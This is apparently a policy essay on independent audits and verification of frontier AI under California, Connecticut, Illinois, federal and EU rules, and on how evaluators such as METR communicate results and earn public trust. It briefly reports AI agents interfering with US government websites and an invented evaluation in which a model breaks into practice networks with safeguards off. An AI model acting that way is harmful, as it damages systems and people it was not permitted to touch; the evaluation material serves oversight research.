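The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical expertise and manage their conflicts of interest. It must also consider whether they have "no operational or management dependence" on the company they assess. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

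Designation gives an evaluator no powers, and no company has to hire an IVO or show it anything. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence, but nobody has to publish an IVO's findings. The statute sets 2028 as the agency's deadline for setting up the scheme, so the first designations may come later, although Kalkar and colleagues write that evaluators must receive their designation by 2028.

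AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, is stricter. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a nonprofit that checks whether a company has done so may have to register as an auditor even if it charges nothing. An evaluator working on its own initiative might not have to, because the registration law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".

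Registered auditors have to follow four main rules on independence:

- They can't audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself.
- They can't audit anything they helped to design or run.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or discuss a job with the company during it.
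- Nobody may work on an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit.

Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. Under the final law, they can begin discussing one the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes to be hired therefore has a reason to be lenient, and the law does little to counter that incentive.

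The auditor delivers its report to the company, not the public. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on both independence and reports.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's scheme is part of a broad consumer protection bill. As Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning the Department of Consumer Protection's Recommendations Regarding Various Statutes* (2026) explains, each applicant chooses the harms it wants to prevent, proposes a definition of acceptable risk, and sets out how it will measure whether a model meets that definition. For example, an applicant might propose that a medical chatbot should give dangerous advice in no more than one answer in 10,000. The commissioner then decides which applicants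 to approve.

Kalkar and colleagues say the state sets these standards, but according to the official analysis, applicants write the first draft. Applicants must be independent third parties and submit their conflict-of-interest policies, but the analysis describes no detailed test of independence. Approved applicants share data with the attorney general, report every year, and reassess a model after any important change.

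Companies have a reason to volunteer because they can use the verification as evidence if somebody sues them over an injury or property damage. This applies only to harms that the verification covered. A company can't use the verification if the company behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required, and no company can use it against the attorney general or a state agency.

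The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the state should know how many companies have joined, but probably not whether verified models cause less harm.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Of the three states with frontier safety laws, only Illinois requires developers to undergo independent audits. Neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

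The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to check that it has complied. A company that meets these thresholds later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

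The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but no official approves the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make them read those materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as confidentiality allows. State officials have an express right only to a redacted copy, which limits their ability to check whether the redactions hide anything important.

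The audit covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. As in California, the developer chooses most of the limits in its framework, so an auditor could find that the developer fully complied with a weak framework.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest developer covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. These penalties also apply when a developer breaks its own framework, so an audit report that finds a breach could lead the attorney general to bring a case.

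### Two proposals in Congress

Both federal proposals would combine official licences with regular assessments, which no state has done. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed IVOs to check every six months that very large developers are reducing catastrophic risks. The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

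Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of state rules, but only if state officials find that the federal rules include audits substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's. If Congress overrode the state law, that condition would no longer protect the audits.

Neither proposal had become law when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

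### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to testing the models themselves. No public body licenses the evaluators, but they need relevant expertise and good security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

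A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception will matter less as the number of evaluators grows.

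Signatories of the European code also promise to give outside evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable versions, its chains of thought, and versions with few safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. Signatories thus commit to providing the kind of free access that critics treat as a weakness when METR receives it.

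The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand access for them, including to source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The experts work for the Commission, which decides when to investigate and what they should examine.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no comparable powers. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press and others reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that follows it can apparently still choose its own evaluators and negotiate terms with them, as OpenAI did in November.

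### One evaluator under two schemes

The 30-person evaluator from the earlier budget could seek official work in early 2029. Developer X gives it $2 million a year of free model use, and donors pay all its other costs. One of its researchers left X's monitoring team eight months ago. The evaluator applies for designation and registration in California and offers to audit X under the Illinois law.

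In California, the donations should cause no difficulty because they don't come from X, but the free model use might. It is worth about 12% of the evaluator's budget, and the agency will ask whether the evaluator depends on X to operate. The evaluator could show that its donors would cover the cost, or that it could do most of its work with other companies' models. If it could show neither, the agency would have good reason to refuse.

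Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit doesn't by itself make an auditor biased, but the law gives no such assurance about gifts. An evaluator that wants to audit X would therefore face less legal risk if X paid it $2 million for the audit than if it did the audit for free and kept using $2 million of free tokens from X for other research. Its safest course is to pay list price for the tokens it uses in other research, and to use X's models free of charge only for the audit.

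The former employee can't work on an audit of X's monitoring for another four months, but her 29 colleagues can. If she had worked in X's sales team, she could probably work on it now too.

The evaluator would probably qualify, but it could then demand nothing. X could ignore its designation and hire someone else, or nobody.

In Illinois, the evaluator has to persuade X to hire it but doesn't have to file an application. The ban on financial interests would rule it out if it owned shares in X. It's less clear whether free tokens count, because they benefit the evaluator without giving it ownership of X, and the law doesn't define "financial interest". The former employee faces no waiting period, but if she works on the audit, the report must name her and disclose any conflict of interest. The evaluator would also have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so it might need to recruit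 an accountant.

If X hired the evaluator, the evaluator could demand far more than it could in California. It could insist on seeing internal documents, including the hidden parts of X's published reports. But the law gives a right to "materials" and doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff. The evaluator could argue that it can't assess X's internal controls without doing both. If X still refused, the evaluator could describe the refusal in its report or decline to sign, and the attorney general might then argue that X had not had a proper audit. X could also choose a less demanding auditor the following year.

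None of the three states has appointed anyone to settle such a dispute quickly. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator whose decision would bind both sides. A company could offer the arbitrator an alternative to the information it didn't want to share. They would also let an evaluator issue an official finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't improve its result by withholding records. Even public auditors can have trouble getting access. Michigan's state auditors struggled to examine an automated unemployment benefits system because the agency running it depended on a private supplier for the data.

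### The dispute over verification organisations

Supporters of IVOs expect them to know more than a government department and to change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Speed is an advantage because tests soon become outdated as models improve. A test written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2028.

The usual objection is that there isn't yet enough expertise to license. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors have no agreed standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that registering them anyway would lead to audits of uneven quality. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but Kalkar and colleagues, who support IVOs, also agree that expertise is lacking. Supporters can reply that registration makes auditors declare their standards, so others can compare them. Kalkar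 and colleagues suggest going further and testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do. For example, an official could plant known faults in a system and see which evaluators find them.

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which AI companies shape the rules for their own assessors. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Illinois lawmakers amended the bill's provisions on auditors' qualifications, audit content and confidentiality after Anthropic and others raised concerns, Capitol News Illinois reported. Defenders can answer that officials need advice from people who understand the systems, and that California's groups must also include safety experts. Officials can consult companies without being captured if they still make the decisions, and the Illinois audit remained compulsory after the amendments. Capture would be easier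 to judge if agencies published who had asked for each change.

Illinois developers choose and pay their own auditors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008, so they could shop for lenient ones. In Connecticut, a company could also look for the verifier with the loosest definition of acceptable risk. Defenders point to the bans on tying assessors' pay to their results, and to Connecticut's power to remove a verifier whose process is ineffective or misleading.

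Those safeguards would catch crude corruption, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did. This is the best-supported of the criticisms, and none of the three states has addressed it. A pooled fund that assigned evaluators would address it, but none of the states has created one.

**Legal protection for developers.** As written in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to the earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over an injury, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Proving this might have been very hard with little access to the developer's records.

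Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, whether a company has had an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. The argument for the presumption was that companies need a reason to volunteer for audits. That argument still has some force, since a company considering a voluntary audit in California now gets an uncertain benefit and may worry that an unfavourable report will end up in court. Connecticut's compromise, which lets an audit count as evidence but creates no presumption, seems better than the 2025 version. Illinois makes audits compulsory, so it doesn't have to offer developers anything in return.

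The Illinois law covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A hiring system that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants would not count. Kalkar and colleagues find the federal proposals just as narrow, along with a draft bill from Anthropic that would have the government act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe. They worry that evaluators will study what concerns developers, while hospitals, employers and the public learn little about the systems they use.

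One reply is that other laws already cover many everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, and that suing a company after a catastrophe is a poor substitute for preventing it. The criticism also applies less to California and Connecticut, whose schemes aren't limited to catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents thought IVOs were most useful where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse". The survey supports concentrating on serious risks, but the Illinois threshold is much higher than that. Losing a family home after a faulty decision about benefits, for example, is also hard to reverse.

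### Nonprofits or large commercial auditors

The number of assessments the law requires will influence who does them. If the Illinois law covered ten developers, it would require ten audits a year, and a federal law with assessments every six months would require 20. A few specialised nonprofits could handle much of that, but they could not check every company that uses AI to screen job applicants or approve loans. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI for at least one business function. A legal duty to assess even a small share of these uses would mostly create work for large firms.

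Commercial auditors seem to see an opportunity in AB 1405. The chief executive of BABL AI, which audits AI systems, testified in favour of the bill. Accounting firms may gain even more, since they can follow their existing professional rules instead of the new ones other auditors have to meet.

Registration fees could also favour large firms. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large firm could pass this on to clients, but an evaluator that charges developers nothing would have to ask its donors to cover it. The agency could avoid this by basing fees on each auditor's income.

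Liability is a bigger threat. Someone injured by an AI system might sue the auditor that approved it, and a developer might sue over a leak of its secrets. The hypothetical evaluator has a reserve of about $8.5 million, so losing one $20 million case could force it to close. Insurance would help, but insurers have little record of such claims and might charge a small organisation a high premium. A large firm can spread the cost over thousands of clients.

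The immunity in the Great American AI Act draft would reduce this disadvantage, but it would also protect firms that were unintentionally careless. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection only for auditors that follow established best practices. This is a better rule, though courts can't apply it until someone establishes those practices.

Nonprofits have an advantage under conflict-of-interest rules. Accenture's wider partnership with Anthropic, for example, looks like the kind of business relationship that AB 1405 forbids. It might be allowed in Illinois, where the rule mentions only a financial interest in the other party. Any large firm that sells consulting or software to developers could face similar questions, while a charity with no other business would not.

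The two kinds of organisation may end up working together. Illinois accepts auditors that contract with technical experts, and Brundage and colleagues also favour subcontracting and consortia. An accounting firm could examine the developer's records and sign the report, while a nonprofit tested the developer's models. The nonprofit would avoid some of the insurance and paperwork, but the firm would control the final wording, and the nonprofit's pay would come indirectly from the developer. METR would have to decide whether indirect payment was compatible with refusing AI companies' money.

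## What public analysis does for citizens' understanding and trust

Under legal schemes, an auditor's report mostly goes to the company and to officials. Citizens hear about evaluators' work later, if at all, through news stories and social media, and have to decide how much to believe.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who devoted her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures to trust, argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, which people give to those who deserve it and refuse to those who don't. People who trust a swindler, for example, would do better to trust less. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness depends on whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable in the task at hand. By this reasoning, evaluators should not be judged by whether they raise public trust in AI.

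Suppose 70% of the public trusts a careful evaluator and 70% trusts a careless one. A publicity campaign that raises both figures to 80% increases trust without helping anyone tell the two apart. An exposé that raises trust in the careful evaluator to 75% and cuts trust in the careless one to 40% lowers average trust to 57.5%, but it leaves the public better off because it helps people distinguish between them.

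### From a published result to a decision

A finding helps a citizen only if an evaluator publishes it, somebody reports it accurately, and the citizen understands it, believes it and can use it. Any step can fail, as when a developer redacts the evidence or a journalist changes an important word. A poll asked Americans about "independent safety standards" for AI companies, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) described them as "benchmarks". A standard is a requirement, but a company can take a benchmark test without having to pass it.

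Readers may also understand a result but trust it too much or too little, for example because they like or dislike the evaluator's donors. Some people who understand and believe a result still can't act on it. A patient, for instance, can't choose which AI system the hospital uses.

If each of the four steps after publication works for 80% of the people who reach it, only about 41% will end up using a finding they have understood correctly.

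### What the polls measured

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac, which pays for its own polls, interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Newspaper reports on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had interfered with US government websites may have raised the figure.

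The New York Times' coverage of the attack on Hugging Face probably didn't raise public support for independent review of AI models by much. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported on 13 July, a week before that coverage, that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

Wording probably matters more, since few people will say they oppose safety when a question offers no alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between required and voluntary review, and 65% chose required review while 22% chose voluntary. The institute favours regulation and surveyed a different population, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But 65% is a large majority, and a better guide to how people might divide in a real political argument.

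Fathom's 2025 survey asked directly about independent verification organisations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of the idea and 70% considered it "an important first step". Fathom campaigns for these organisations. Its figures may still be accurate, but the question wording matters, and Kalkar and colleagues give neither the wording nor the sample size. Few respondents can have heard of such an organisation before, so most were presumably reacting to Fathom's description.

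Support for the idea may also reflect distrust of companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the executives of AI companies. Verasight found that 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide how it develops, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies in fourth place.

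None of these poll questions named METR or any other actual evaluator, so the polls can't show whether people would believe METR if it said a risk was low, or whether they would be right to. Someone can want AI tested without trusting a particular evaluator, or trust the evaluator without trusting AI. Gallup found majority support for independent expert testing of AI, while only 2% of American adults fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions.

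A more useful poll would describe two evaluators, one with good methods and few conflicts of interest and the other with poor methods and many conflicts, and measure whether people trusted the first more. It could also describe METR accurately, including that it receives free tokens and that its staff have friends at AI companies.

### Whether labels and disclosures change trust

Studies of whether certification makes people trust AI have had mixed results. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels significantly increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But because the survey used hypothetical scenarios, it couldn't test whether a real product deserved that trust.

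*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024), a preregistered online study of seals for AI systems, found that the seals had no general effect on trust. Trust increased only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A seal from a new evaluator that nobody knows may therefore do nothing. This arguably protects the public, since people who ignore unfamiliar seals are harder to fool.

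Some seals deserve to be ignored. The economist Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) reported that websites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. A voluntary AI certification scheme with weak criteria could attract untrustworthy companies in the same way.

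The best experiments on disclosed funding come from outside AI. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The doctors were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial than after a mediocre one. But whatever the trial's quality, their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company as when it was the government.

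Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the added exaggeration.

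An evaluator that publishes its conflicts of interest should also explain what it did about them. A reader who learns only that an evaluator uses a developer's models for free has to guess how much to discount its findings. The reader can judge them better knowing that the evaluator could pay for the models itself, or that another organisation repeated the test.

### How people misread the time-horizon chart

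People can misread a result even when the evaluator publishes everything needed to interpret it, as METR's chart of time horizons shows. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, listed common misreadings of it.

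Many readers mistake the horizon for the time a model can work alone, and they also take the figure as exact. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He added that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, though people usually want to know this on launch day.

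A more serious mistake is to apply a result about software to all work. Kwa notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Epoch AI points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people with access to models with one-hour horizons still spend much of their day on email.

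Doubling an AI system's time horizon also does not halve the human work. A system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to fix. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

In a note on its communications, METR (2025) acknowledged that many people had misread the chart as a claim about all tasks. The paper discussed the chart's limited scope at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post, which many more people probably read.

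Some critics think the chart itself deserves less trust. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. Kwa argues in the chart's defence that the long-run trend matters more than any single model's figure, and that horizons spanning several orders of magnitude are enough to estimate it. Both points seem right. The chart is good evidence that AI systems have improved rapidly at software tasks over several years, but it is a poor way to rank two models released within a few months of each other.

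When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%. The change was well within the margin of error, but the old chart still appears on slides and in articles whose readers never saw the correction. METR could make copies less misleading by printing the uncertainty range, the kind of task and the date on the chart.

### The trial that found programmers slower with AI

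METR's other widely reported result seemed to point the opposite way. Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

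In its communications note, METR explains that it considered leading with the finding that programmers overestimate AI's help, which had stronger evidence and was more likely to hold elsewhere than the finding that AI slowed them down. It feared that people would take a headline about a slowdown as proof that AI was useless. But METR's researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, and playing down a result that seemed to conflict with this belief would have let their opinions shape how they presented the evidence. METR therefore led with the slowdown, and put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle of the main graph, since many people would see nothing else.

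METR described its finding that AI slowed developers by 19% as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in a specific setting. Reuters kept an important qualification in its headline, which reported that AI slowed down "some experienced software developers". But people can go on quoting the 19% figure for years after it goes out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February, warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

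| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with AI making no difference. But the trial probably missed much of AI's benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considered its data very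 weak evidence of how much.

Most of this was lost on social media. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that METR's new research showed an 18% productivity boost. The posts presented the most favourable figure, which came from ten people, as a general finding and left out METR's warning. They also got the arithmetic wrong, because someone who needs 18% less time per task gets about 22% more done per hour.

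METR published the data, so people who doubted its summary could do their own analysis. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks the programmers expected AI to shorten substantially. Reanalysis can't recover the tasks that nobody submitted, but it gives readers a reason other than METR's reputation to trust its numbers.

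METR says that it generally puts accuracy ahead of influence and tries not to sacrifice understanding for clicks. The second trial shows how this can limit an evaluator's reach, because "We can't tell" is harder to spread than "19% slower". If the evaluator's message doesn't spread, people will hear someone else's version instead.

### Reports that readers can question

Most evaluation reports leave out the facts a sceptical reader would want first. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 on how fully they disclosed the context of the tests, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (a comprehensive account). Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluator had tested, but only 0.35 on the access and resources it had, and 0.15 on how it was chosen and paid.

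Independent evaluators did no better than developers at disclosing payment. The only three reports that scored above zero on this came from developers, and all three of METR's scored zero. METR has since disclosed much more about its funding, though not in those reports. Staufer and colleagues propose a standard section, called an audit card, that would cover these matters, state the evaluation's assumptions and limits, and explain when its findings would no longer hold.

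*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces an online tool that combines scattered benchmark results into one record. The tool shows whether a report gives enough detail to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Readers can choose a view for researchers or a simpler one for people working on policy.

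The tool also lets readers trace a headline score to its source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a collection called MATH-500. Without this detail, someone comparing it with another model's "MATH" score could be comparing different tests.

Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 100,000 published results. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. Lay readers therefore have reason to be wary of any score that nobody has repeated.

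Evaluation Cards may still be too technical for most citizens. The people interviewed were evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Flagging missing information also doesn't show what a score means for someone using a chatbot at work. The cards cover benchmark results, so they would be less useful for METR's reviews of safety arguments.

### A model public statement

Evaluators could reach more people with a statement short enough for a journalist to reprint. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose, method, uncertainty and limits, identify the exact system they tested, and disclose conflicts of interest. They should withhold details that would help criminals or let developers train models on the test. The statement below applies this advice to an invented test by the 30-person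 evaluator from earlier sections.

> In March 2029 we tested whether Developer X's newest model could break into computer networks without human help. We used 100 practice networks and the version that X planned to release. With its safeguards off, the model broke into 62 networks. On a different set of similar networks, we would expect between 52 and 71. With its safeguards on, it refused to try in 97 cases and failed in the other three. Donors paid for this work. X paid us nothing, but gives us free use of its models, worth about $2 million a year. One of our researchers used to work for X and took no part. X removed two paragraphs about its monitoring from our full report. We disagree with one of the removals, but neither removal affects our conclusion. We have withheld the model's methods because criminals could copy them. This result does not show that the model is safe. Nobody was defending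 the practice networks, so real ones may be harder to attack. We had ten days, and a determined attacker with more time might get past the safeguards. We did not test any other danger, and our findings do not apply to later versions.

The statement gives a range as well as a score because small differences between scores are often meaningless. In the Canadian post's example, two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, but their ranges overlap so much that there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better.

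An evaluator should test a statement like this before relying on it. It could show half of its volunteers the statement and the other half an ordinary system card summary, then ask everyone whether the result proves that the model is safe. If 60% answered correctly after the summary and 70% after the statement, about 700 volunteers would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would cost very little compared with the evaluation.

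### What consumer testing can teach evaluators

Consumer testing bodies are a precedent for trust in an actual tester. Consumer Reports, which examined the voice-cloning products mentioned earlier, has tested goods since 1936. It buys them anonymously in shops and accepts no advertising. Germany's parliament set up a similar body, Stiftung Warentest, in 1964.

One of Consumer Reports' worst mistakes provides unusually good evidence of how people use its results. In January 2007, it published a report that failed most of the infant car seats it had tested, then withdrew it two weeks later because the laboratory had run the crash tests at far too high a speed. In *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011), Uri Simonsohn studied the prices of second-hand seats in online auctions. Buyers responded to the ratings when they came out and stopped responding after the retraction, which shows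 that they believed both the ratings and the admission of error.

AI evaluators can also retract errors promptly and refuse advertising, but they will find it harder to copy the simple comparisons that make consumer tests useful. METR avoided such comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report partly because it needs developers' goodwill, whereas a consumer magazine can buy a car without asking the carmaker. An overall grade could also mislead, because a model that resists misuse by criminals may still treat job applicants unfairly. Separate grades for different uses would be less misleading, at least for public models that evaluators can test without permission.

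### Citizens' part in choosing the tests

Stiftung Warentest's readers can judge whether it tests things they care about, such as washing machines. It's less clear whether AI evaluators test what worries the public. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, but people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. METR focuses on loss of control, while SecureBio's work on biological risks is closer to the public's main worry.

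This isn't a reason for METR to study something else, since people can't ask for tests of dangers they haven't heard of. But someone has to decide how the whole field divides its effort, and at present it is mostly donors and developers who do. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria. Citizens could also take part more directly.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the results. A similar process could choose what evaluators test. A panel of randomly selected citizens could spend a few days hearing from evaluators, developers and people harmed by AI systems, then rank the harms they most want investigated. Specialists would still design the tests, because the panel wouldn't know how to measure those harms.

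A pooled fund would be well placed to run such a panel, since it could spend part of its budget on the panel's choices and the rest on risks that only specialists are likely to notice. It should have to publish its reasons for rejecting any of the panel's requests. Otherwise developers and evaluators could use the panel to make their existing plans look popular.
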